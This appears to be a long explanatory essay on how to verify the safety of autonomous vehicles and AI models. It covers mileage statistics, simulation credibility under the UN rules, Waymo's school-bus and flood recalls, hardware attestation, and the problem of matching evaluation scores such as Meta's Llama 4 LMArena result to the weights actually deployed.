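The most serious failures are too rare for any of these robot studies to measure. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark for human drivers was 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

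If a car causes *λ* deaths per mile, the 3/*n* rule puts *λ* below about 3/*n* after *n* miles without a death. To bring that bound down to the human rate, the car needs

*n* ≈ 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. One death along the way would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

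Even a car ten times as safe as the benchmark would have only a 74% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one exactly as safe as the benchmark would have a 5% chance. Less serious events are much easier to study, since the same calculation gives 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. But a low crash rate does not guarantee a low death rate, because a car might avoid most minor collisions and still fail to brake for people at night.

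Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, part of a mailing-list discussion of their report, Thomas (2016) added that the cars must also face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

The calculation assumes a single value of *λ*, but *λ* can change whenever the software does. If the developer of those hundred cars updates the software every month, each version drives about 1.8 million miles. Even if no one dies in those miles, the upper bound is 164 deaths per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate. Combining the miles of all past versions only bounds their average rate, and the newest version could be better or worse than that average.

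Miles driven before an update are still useful evidence if the developer can show what the update did not change. A change to the handling of roundabouts may not affect motorway driving if separate code controls each. This is harder to show for a neural network, where further training can change every weight. Developers often update for good reasons, such as fixing a known fault, as Waymo did in its recalls. The new version is then probably safer, although there is less evidence about it.

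A developer could test the new software on recordings of earlier drives. This works until the new software acts differently from the old version. If it brakes sooner, the recording still shows the view from a car that kept going, and the driver behind does not react. From then on, the developer needs a simulator to work out what would have happened.

### Staging rare situations

A simulator can stage a rare situation thousands of times in a day. The overall rate of collisions is

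*F* = Σₖ *q*ₖ*f*ₖ

where *q*ₖ is how often situation *k* occurs per trip and *f*ₖ is the chance of a collision when it does. Suppose a worker steps out from behind a rack on one trip in 10,000, and the vehicle hits the worker in 2% of simulated cases. This situation then adds two collisions per million trips. The supplier can estimate the 2% from a few thousand simulated cases, when ordinary trips would have produced hardly any.

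But the simulator can't supply *q*ₖ, which somebody has to observe in real warehouses. Its estimate of *f*ₖ is only as accurate as its models of friction, delays and workers. A situation that nobody thought of, such as loose pallet wrap catching in a wheel, is missing from the sum.

Google DeepMind's team used its video simulator to look for such situations. An AI model helped generate and select scenes in which a careless movement might do harm. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so even though scissors were in the way. The real robot also behaved unsafely when the team recreated the scenes with real props.

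A simulator needs less accuracy to find failures than to predict a failure rate. Once the team had reproduced the failure on a real robot, it no longer mattered whether the simulator's success rates were too low. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the simulator may lack the physics or the scene that would have caused a failure.

### UN rules on credible simulation

Regulators of driverless cars have to rely partly on simulation for the same reason. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that under these rules the automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must ensure their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria.

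The rules come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries, including the United States, that are expected to bring some or all of it into their own law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. (NHTSA is the American road safety regulator.)

Regulation 185 was not yet in force at the start of December 2026, although UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

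London, who works for the driving simulator vendor rFpro, writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft global regulation required manufacturers to describe their simulation tools, including their suitable uses, limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. Manufacturers also had to document estimates of numerical error and explain any differences between simulated and real results. An amendment proposed in June would require them to document the scope and limitations of each set of tools separately, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

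An assumption about friction is easy to document when it is a number in a physics program. This would be much harder with a video model like Google DeepMind's, because the assumption is spread across the model's weights. A manufacturer using such a model would probably have to rely more on comparisons with real tests.

The rules set no minimum accuracy for simulators. London says a simulator's quality has to be proportionate to the risk. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, authorities judge whether the evidence is suitable and may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a car industry group, objected to this part of the draft. It called the requirements "extremely prescriptive" because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff, and also complained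 that they give no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. Both complaints can be fair, since a rule can specify the paperwork in detail and still let the assessor decide whether the validation is sufficient.

A single accuracy threshold would be hard to choose. An error of 5 centimetres in a simulated position hardly matters on an empty motorway, but could determine whether a car touches a cyclist. There is also no settled way to judge a whole simulator from its parts. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) examines five approaches to credibility, including an existing EU regulation, and finds that all five were designed for stand-alone models. A driving simulator combines models of tyres, cameras and pedestrians. Even if each passes its own checks, the control loop could turn a small error in one into a large error in another.

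Regulation 185 requires more than a count of miles to address rare situations. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post from a company that sells testing software, quotes the requirements. Manufacturers must explain how they chose scenarios and set targets for covering the car's operating scope (the conditions in which it is approved to work), including its edges. The scenarios must include normal driving, situations that call for prompt action to avoid a crash, and faults in the car itself. Assessors then consider whether simulation, test tracks and real roads together cover enough. This should expose many gaps, but it covers only reasonably foreseeable conditions, so the rules also require manufacturers to monitor cars in service.

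Regulation 185 applies to motor vehicles, so the food distributor's pallet carriers would not need approval under it. The safety manager can still ask the supplier for the same documents. If these show that the supplier checked the simulated braking against real floors with friction coefficients from 0.4 to 0.7, the damp floor by the freezer doors, at 0.25, is outside that range. An afternoon of braking tests on that floor, with nobody in the aisle, would give the real stopping distance.

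## Two Waymo recalls as a test of the argument

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has recalled its cars several times over behaviour it discovered only on public roads. Two of these recalls, one over school buses and one over floodwater, show how the five premises apply to a real fleet. A recall here is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect. Waymo changed the software or the operating rules for every affected car before filing each notice.

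### An old feature and a new release

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off, drivers have to stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the signals were still on. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The driving software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The existing feature then worked as designed, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

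| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then carries on |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations for this behaviour |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
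| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides to recall 3,067 vehicles |

A reviewer who looked at the old feature and the new prediction method separately could have approved both. Anthropic's compiler fault was similar because a change to one part of the software exposed a problem in another.

Waymo's monitoring found the first event about a week after the wide deployment, but the fix took another eight weeks to reach every car. Nobody was hit, and Waymo says the sensors that detect people were fully working as the cars went past. Working sensors are a good reason to expect few collisions. The absence of collisions adds little evidence because 12 passes are too small a sample, though there may have been other passes that led to no citation.

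### A correct stop and a wrong answer

Eight weeks after the fix was complete, another Waymo car drove past a school bus, this time after a person gave it the wrong information. It happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear, dry weather, according to preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

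An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out, as did the car behind it.

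The NTSB has not explained why the worker got it wrong. Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page still listed the case as ongoing in April 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how driverless car companies use remote workers.

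Better driving software would not necessarily have prevented this event. Suppose a car asks for help in a fraction *a* of its encounters with stopped school buses, and the workers wrongly tell it to go in a fraction *e* of those. If the software fails in a fraction *s* of the encounters it handles alone, the overall failure rate is

*F* = (1 − *a*)*s* + *ae*

If cars ask 10% of the time and workers are wrong 2% of the time, two in every thousand encounters end in an illegal pass even when *s* is zero. Waymo could reduce this rate by training its workers, or by programming the car to stay put when its cameras show a stop arm, whatever the worker answers. It would also need to measure *e* on the questions that cars send. Cars presumably ask when the view is unclear, so workers may make more mistakes on them than on a random sample of street scenes.

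### Whether the fix worked

Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB later added an event from 25 March to its investigation, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

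This does not prove that the fix failed, because the period after the fix was longer than the period before it. The rollout ended 8 weeks after the first known event on 22 September and about 18 weeks before the event on 25 March. If all the incidents fell between those dates and the fix had no effect on the weekly rate, about 70% of them would have come afterwards. If the fix halved the rate, the share would still be 53%. These figures ignore school holidays and any change in the number of cars, but they show that most of the incidents could have come after a fix that helped a good deal, although halving the rate would hardly satisfy a school district.

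An outsider would need the number of incidents and the number of buses the cars met to tell these possibilities apart. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked the total count as confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

The cause of each later incident matters too. Waymo wrote its fix for cars that moved off to avoid blocking a bus. If that never happened again, and the later incidents came from wrong answers by remote workers, the fix did what Waymo's engineers intended but didn't protect children getting off the bus from the remote workers' errors. NHTSA intends to determine what caused the later incidents. Until it does, nobody outside Waymo can say how many resembled the one on 12 January.

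### Into the floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the defect is that its cars might slow for such water on faster roads but not stop.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, some built as early as March 2022, and Waymo did not trace the defect to any particular release, so the behaviour may have been present for years. Waymo (2026) reports that the fleet had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, three weeks before the flood. Yet the chronology in the recall report begins with this one event. The school bus fault was discovered within days because cars encounter school buses constantly, whereas deep water on a fast road is rare.

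On the day of the flood, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating scope, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. This was an interim remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA recorded that the final remedy was still under development and required an amended report describing it.

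The restriction relies on Waymo to predict where the water will be and does not change what a car does when it reaches deep water, so a car could still drive into flooding from a burst water main on a dry day. However, Waymo could impose the restriction within hours, without first working out how to make the software recognise an impassable flood.

Austin's school district had asked for the same kind of restriction. It wanted Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo refused, saying it believed its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. Cost may have been another reason, since floods are occasional but the school run happens twice a day. But a pause would have prevented the event on 12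 January, even though nobody had yet identified remote workers' answers as a danger.

Waymo restricted its operating scope again in June 2026. According to NHTSA, it recalled its software because cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, and it limited freeway driving as an interim remedy. In November it issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police gave hand signals. California had barred the cars from its freeways a few days earlier, according to Sinkewicz (2026), *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

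### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Despite these faults, Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. By the end of June 2026, they had driven about 271 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares the total with an average human crash rate for the same areas:

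reduction = 1 − crashes observed / (human crash rate × miles driven)

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55. That implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, a reduction of 357, which implies about 78 instead of 435.

Three is a small count, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human benchmark is right, the reduction in serious crashes is between 85% and 99%. Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind these comparisons was peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data.

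Quartz also reports analysts' caveats that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance and that the worst crashes are rare. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, which is too few for a firm comparison of deaths alone. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page gives its human benchmarks as rates for surface streets, so the comparison is less informative about closed freeway lanes.

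None of the 12 cited school bus passes led to a collision, so the crash record would look the same without the fault. The flooded car was empty, so no occupant could be injured. A fleet can therefore have a low crash rate and still behave dangerously around school buses.

The record is also an average over many software releases. The fix came 11 weeks after the August release. At its spring 2026 pace, the fleet would drive about 42 million miles in that time and have an average of 0.5 serious crashes. If a new release tripled the rate of serious crashes, the chance of seeing no more than one in those 11 weeks would still be about 60%. Airbag crashes would give a much earlier warning, since a tripling would raise them from about 12 to 36. Neither count would reveal a fault that had not yet caused a crash.

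A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis can reasonably give great weight to the crash record, but a school district needs to know how often the cars pass a stopped bus compared with other drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates of improper passing before it decided on the recall, but the company did not include them in its notice. Human drivers may set a low standard, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's.

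Unlike human drivers, cars running the same release share its faults. A careless driver endangers the children on one route, but the August release put the same fault into about 3,000 cars. The fix reached all of them in 12 days, faster than any campaign could improve human driving.

### Which premises failed

Waymo does not say in either recall report what it had simulated or tested beforehand. The reports rule out some explanations, but several remain possible.

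| Premise | Autumn 2025 school bus fault | 12 January event | April 2026 flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound measurement | In doubt if tests ended once the car had stopped | In doubt if tests counted asking for help as a success | In doubt if tests counted slowing down as a success |
| Unchanged configuration | Failed: new predictions changed the effect of an old feature | No sign of failure | No sign of failure |
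| Similar users and conditions | In doubt if tests included few long waits for a bus | Failed if tests assumed that remote workers answer correctly | In doubt if tests included few floods on fast roads |
| Physical response as simulated | In doubt if simulated traffic moved unlike real traffic | No sign of failure | In doubt if the simulator treated deep water as passable |
| Same system as tested | Waymo knew the version | Waymo knew the version | Waymo knew the version |

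The school bus fault is the clearest case. Waymo is both the developer and the customer, and it changed its own configuration. It may have tested the new release around school buses and missed the fault, or it may have relied on results from older releases. If it relied on older results, they were out of date, but Waymo had the information to notice that.

On 12 January the weak point was the remote workers who support the system. Waymo may have tested them thoroughly and still encountered a rare mistake, in which case no premise failed and the event is residual risk. One event isn't enough to tell whether such mistakes are rare or common.

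The flood is the hardest to classify. The car detected the water, so the sensors worked at least partly, and the error was in what the software did next. Waymo's engineers may never have tested deep water on a fast road, or they may have tested it and decided that slowing down was enough. More varied tests would have helped in the first case, and a stricter pass mark in the second.

Waymo owned every recalled vehicle and used its records of the software on each one to decide which to recall. Better proof of what was running would not have prevented any of the three events. The food distributor is in a weaker position because the supplier controls the software on its twelve vehicles, and the safety manager can rely only on the supplier's statement of which version they are running.

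## How attestation identifies what is running

Attestation uses a part of the machine that the software cannot alter to report what the machine has loaded. A version number displayed on each vehicle's screen would be less reliable, because if the supplier has replaced the software, the replacement controls the screen and may still show the old number.

### Who vouches for what

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, supplies the usual vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334. It is informational, not a formal standard, and describes roles and messages without specifying a protocol.

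| Role | What it does | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, a set of claims about its own hardware and software | The computer on a vehicle |
| Endorser | Issues an endorsement, which vouches for the attester's ability to collect and sign evidence | The maker of that computer's processor |
| Reference value provider | Supplies reference values, the hashes that the evidence should match | The supplier |
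| Verifier | Checks the evidence against the endorsements and reference values, and issues a result | A testing firm |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The distributor, under the safety manager's policy |

One organisation can fill several roles. This matters to the distributor because, if the supplier provides the reference values, it can add the cheaper model from its overnight update to the list, and all twelve vehicles will pass. To know whether the tested model is running, a safety manager needs a reference value that the evaluators recorded when they tested it.

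The result can reach the relying party by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to anyone who asks. Apple does something similar for company-managed devices. Its servers check a device's request and issue a certificate containing only the properties they could confirm, and the device passes the certificate to the company's management service. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work because the attester can reuse the signed result, but that result may be older than the relying party would like.

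The relying party can also be a machine. Birkholz and colleagues list one use in which dangerous equipment accepts commands only from a computer with approved software. In the warehouse, the motor controller could require an attestation result each morning and keep the vehicle parked if it doesn't receive one.

### From the chip to the weights file

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from a file, and in practice nobody can find two files with the same one. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of the software loaded. A vehicle's computer could attest to its model in seven steps:

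1. The chip maker builds in a private signing key and a small program in read-only memory. These are the root of trust. No earlier program can check them, so the maker has to vouch for them.
2. When the computer starts, the read-only program hashes the bootloader, which loads the operating system, before running it. The bootloader does the same for the operating system, the operating system for the program that serves the model, and that program for the weights file.
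3. Each hash goes into a protected register, which software can add to but not overwrite.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs the register's contents together with the nonce.
6. The verifier checks the signature, using a chain of certificates that leads from the chip's key to the manufacturer's.
7. The verifier compares the hashes with the reference values.

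The order in the second step matters because each program measures the next one before handing over control. The bootloader measures the operating system before it runs, so a malicious operating system cannot prevent its own measurement.

The register works by hashing its old contents together with the new measurement. If *H* is the hash function, *F*ₖ the *k*th file and ‖ means joining two strings, then

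*R*ₖ = *H*(*R*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*F*ₖ))

Each value depends on all the earlier ones. Software that loads later can change the register again, but it cannot find an input that restores the value the register would have had if that software had not loaded. Restarting the computer clears the register and restarts the measurements.

Without the nonce, a vehicle with new software could send a report it signed last month. The nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier requested it, but not when the computer did the hashing, which may have been at its last start, weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that the attester's state might change immediately after it produces the evidence. Signed timestamps are an alternative to nonces, but many trusted execution environments have no trusted clock.

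Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) proposes limiting how stale the evidence gets by treating access to sensitive data as a lease that expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. If the distributor renewed each vehicle's access to orders once a day, a replacement model that showed up in the next attestation could work for at most a day.

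Because of the certificate chain, the verifier needs only the manufacturer's public key and does not have to know every chip in advance. The chain shows that a genuine chip signed the report, but it does not show whose vehicle the chip is in. A computer in the supplier's office could answer for all twelve vehicles. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The distributor would therefore have to record the twelve chips' public keys when the vehicles arrive.

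The final comparison can become unwieldy, because ten components with three approved versions each allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, acceptable register values. Instead of listing them all, verifiers can also ask the computer for the individual hashes and recompute the register from them. If the result equals the signed value, the list of hashes is accurate, and verifiers can check it against just 30 approved hashes. A common format for publishing reference values and endorsements was still a draft in March 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

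### One changed byte

Suppose a toy model has five weights, each stored as one byte. The evaluators test it and record its SHA-256 hash. Someone then changes the first weight from 104 to 72.

| Weights file | Bytes | SHA-256 hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 104, 101, 108, 108, 111 | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Loaded on the vehicle | 72, 101, 108, 108, 111 | 185f8db32271fe25 |

The bytes are also the character codes for "hello" and "Hello", so anyone can repeat this with an ordinary hash program. The vehicle's chip signs a register that contains the second hash. The signature and certificates are valid and the nonce is fresh, but the verifier rejects the evidence because the measurement does not match the reference value.

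A real model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, but its 256-bit hash is the same length as the toy model's. The chance that a different file happens to have the same hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

A safety manager can tell from a hash mismatch that the file differs from the tested one, but not how much the difference matters. Changing one byte out of 16 billion would probably make no noticeable difference to how the vehicle drives, but the file would fail the check just as a different model would. The same weights saved in another file format would also fail. After a mismatch, somebody still has to find out whether the file is worse than the tested one.

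### Keeping the owner of the machine out

If the model runs on a rented server, an administrator with control of the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines, could alter the weights in memory after the server has hashed them. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can attest to what it loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) names Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture as leading examples. The processor encrypts the environment's memory and is meant to keep out even the operating system and hypervisor.

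In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) describe the problem attestation addresses as doubt that an output came from running a stated program on a stated input. They add that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program when people suspect them of running another.

Whether the evidence identifies the model depends on how the programmers set up the environment. In TDX, according to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, run-time registers record the later stages of the boot chain. The weights usually load after those stages. If the serving program never records their hash, the evidence identifies the program but not the model. The programmers can fix this by recording the hash, or by writing the expected hash into the serving program and making it refuse any other file. In the second case, the program's measurement also covers the weights.

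A customer also needs to know that its requests go to the environment that supplied the evidence. Otherwise a host could keep one correctly configured machine to answer challenges and send the real work to a cheaper one. To prevent this, the environment usually generates an encryption key and includes the public half in its signed evidence. Google Cloud provides software that sets up this kind of encrypted session, so that only the attested server can decrypt a prompt. The environment can also sign its answers to create a permanent record. Bicakci proposes this for AI that helps score grant applications, with a signed record linking each application, the model, the scoring rules and the output.

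Suppliers often want attestation for their own protection. Birkholz and colleagues describe another use, in which a manufacturer gives the key to decrypt a model only to a device that has passed attestation, so that not even the customer can see the weights. A supplier that already does this has built most of what the distributor needs, because the same evidence could also go to the distributor's verifier.

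Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), outside the main processor. Microsoft warns that a privileged host may be able to read or modify decrypted weights on their way to the GPU if that path is unprotected. The GPU therefore needs its own signing key and certificates. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several attesters a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the others and sends it to the verifier with its own. The AI company Prem documents one version, in which an AMD processor measures the virtual machine as it boots, software inside the virtual machine fetches evidence from an NVIDIA GPU, and libraries on the customer's device verify the evidence.

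Two valid signatures could still come from chips in different machines. To rule this out, the measured software in the virtual machine has to check the GPU's evidence, open an encrypted link to that same GPU, and refuse to send the weights to any other. The verifier can rely on this behaviour if the software's hash matches that of code someone has inspected. The GPU's evidence mainly covers its identity, firmware and settings, so the hash of the weights still has to come from the main processor's side.

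### Signed files and the history of a build

Software attestation consists of signed statements about files. These statements can be true even if no machine is running the files. (Google Cloud uses "software attested" differently, to classify running virtual machines by their root of trust.) Each kind of evidence supports different claims and depends on different people.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Whom the reader has to trust |
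|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | Who published this file, and has anyone changed it since? | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Signed build record | Which source, inputs and build system produced it? | The operator of the build system |
| Reproducible build | Does this source code produce exactly this file? | At least one of the people who rebuilt it |
| Public log | Did the publisher disclose this release to everyone? | People who watch the log |
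| Component inventory | Which libraries, data sets and base models went into it? | Whoever compiled the list |
| Hardware attestation | Did this machine load it? | The chip maker and the provider of the reference values |

To sign a weights file, the publisher hashes it and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is genuine. But the supplier in the warehouse example would sign both the tested model and its cheaper replacement. The tested file could stay on a vehicle's disk, with a valid signature, while the vehicle runs the other one. Checking the signature involves only the file and the public key, so it can't show which model the vehicle is running.

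Hardware attestation can show that a machine loaded a file, but not where the file came from. Microsoft concludes that customers need evidence of the file's origin as well as attestation, because an approved machine can load a poisoned file, and even a trusted file can run on a machine that has been compromised.

A build record describes how a file was made. For a program, it might name the source code version, the compiler and the build server. For weights, it could name the training code, the base model and the hashes of the data sets. An attacker who controls the build server can produce a false record with a valid signature, so Microsoft wants the build system to attest to its own software too. The verifier then follows the chain back until it reaches hardware it accepts.

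A reproducible build lets people check a published program without trusting the build server. Independent people compile the same source code and compare hashes, and if the files are identical, the published program contains only what its source and build tools put there. This works for serving software but is difficult for weights, because training adds up huge quantities of rounded numbers in an order that can vary between runs. In a common 16-bit format, (2,048 + 1) − 2,048 comes out as 0, because the format cannot represent 2,049, while (2,048 − 2,048) + 1 comes out as 1. Such differences accumulate over a training run, and a single different bit is enough to change the hash, so buyers of a trained model will usually have to settle for a build record.

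A public log guards against a publisher that gives one customer a special version. The publisher must enter every release in a list that anyone can read, and customers' software refuses releases that are not on it. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, so a customer can confirm that an entry is present without downloading the whole list. This takes about 20 hashes for a list of a million entries, and the number grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

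An inventory is most useful after release. If someone finds a flaw in an image-reading library, a supplier with inventories can look up which of its products contain that library. Matching those inventories to attested hashes would also show which of the distributor's vehicles are running the flawed version.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple combines most of these methods in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles iPhone, iPad and Mac requests too demanding for a model on the device. Apple designed it to protect privacy and wants users to be able to confirm that the servers run software outsiders can inspect. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), which introduced the design, describes the following arrangement for servers with Apple's own chips.

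Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution during manufacture, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Staff check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys rooted in the server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over this provisioning system.

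The server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine, and nobody can add to the approved code while the server is running. Apple also left out remote shells, which administrators normally use to log in and repair servers. These restrictions make the measurement more informative, because a server that accepted new code after starting could soon no longer match its measurement.

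Apple records the measurements of every production release in a public log that it can add to but cannot alter without detection. When a user makes a request, the device automatically gets a list of available servers and checks their certificates. It then encrypts the request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a logged release can decrypt it.

Apple promised to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or when relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. A device may therefore send data to a release that no outsider has yet examined. During that period the log acts as a deterrent, because it commits Apple to a release that researchers can later check against the logged measurement. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple also released a detailed security guide and a virtual laboratory for researchers.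 Such inspection can find real faults, and Apple paid $150,000 for one in 2026, according to Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*.

Apple's design is less helpful to someone who wants to know how the model behaves. Apple protects the model files against alteration in the same way as the code, but its list of what it will publish covers the operating system, applications and other executables, and does not mention weights. An outsider can establish that the server handles data as promised without being able to test the model it runs.

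In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says these servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only releases it has approved. It also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, at least two roots of trust from independent vendors must support the attestation, so forging one vendor's signature would not be enough.

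Apple also decided not to rely on the trusted execution environment alone. It requires the host's firmware and operating system to be open to inspection too, although TDX is meant to make trusting them unnecessary. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the host software for this purpose.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes the result as three layers of hardware trust. Apple said it would phase in the full protections on Google's servers during a summer preview, and promised an updated security guide and details of its research programme later in the year. Until Apple publishes both, the original service on Apple's chips is the better documented example.

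Google launched its own service, Private AI Compute, with a design validated by an external auditor, and left further attestation mechanisms for later. An auditor can assess things that a hash can't show, such as whether the design makes sense, but the findings apply only to the system the auditor saw, whereas Apple's devices repeat their check whenever they send a request.

### What a valid attestation supports

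Bicakci reduces the verifier's work to three checks: the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement matches a trusted reference, and the nonce is fresh. If a vehicle passes all three, the safety manager has evidence for this proposition:

After the verifier issues a challenge, a device uses a key certified by the chip's manufacturer to sign a report. According to the report, the files the device has measured since it last started have the expected hashes.

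The evidence is only as good as several assumptions behind it:

- The manufacturer certified only keys inside genuine chips, and nobody has copied this one.
- The root of trust, and each program after it, measured the next file correctly before using it.
- Nobody can forge the signature or construct a different file with the same hash.
- The reference values are correct, and the verifier compared them honestly.

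The safety manager can conclude that the tested system is now driving the vehicle only if several further assumptions hold. The reference values must come from the copy that the evaluators tested. Evaluators can also attest to their test runs, which ties a result to a particular hash. The measured files must include everything that shaped the test result, such as the weights, standing instructions and filters, and none of it can have changed in memory since it was measured. The attested computer must also be the one making the decisions. A vehicle's onboard computer could pass every check while an unattested model on the supplier's server controls the vehicle.

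## Tying an evaluation result to the model in service

Evaluation results usually identify a model by name rather than by a hash of its weights. A verifier needs the hash because a developer can give the same name to different weights.

### A leaderboard score for another Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta's announcement gave it a score of 1417, the second highest on LMArena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The announcement mentioned that Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version", which was tuned for conversation and had different weights from the released version. When LMArena added the released version to its ranking, it came 32nd.

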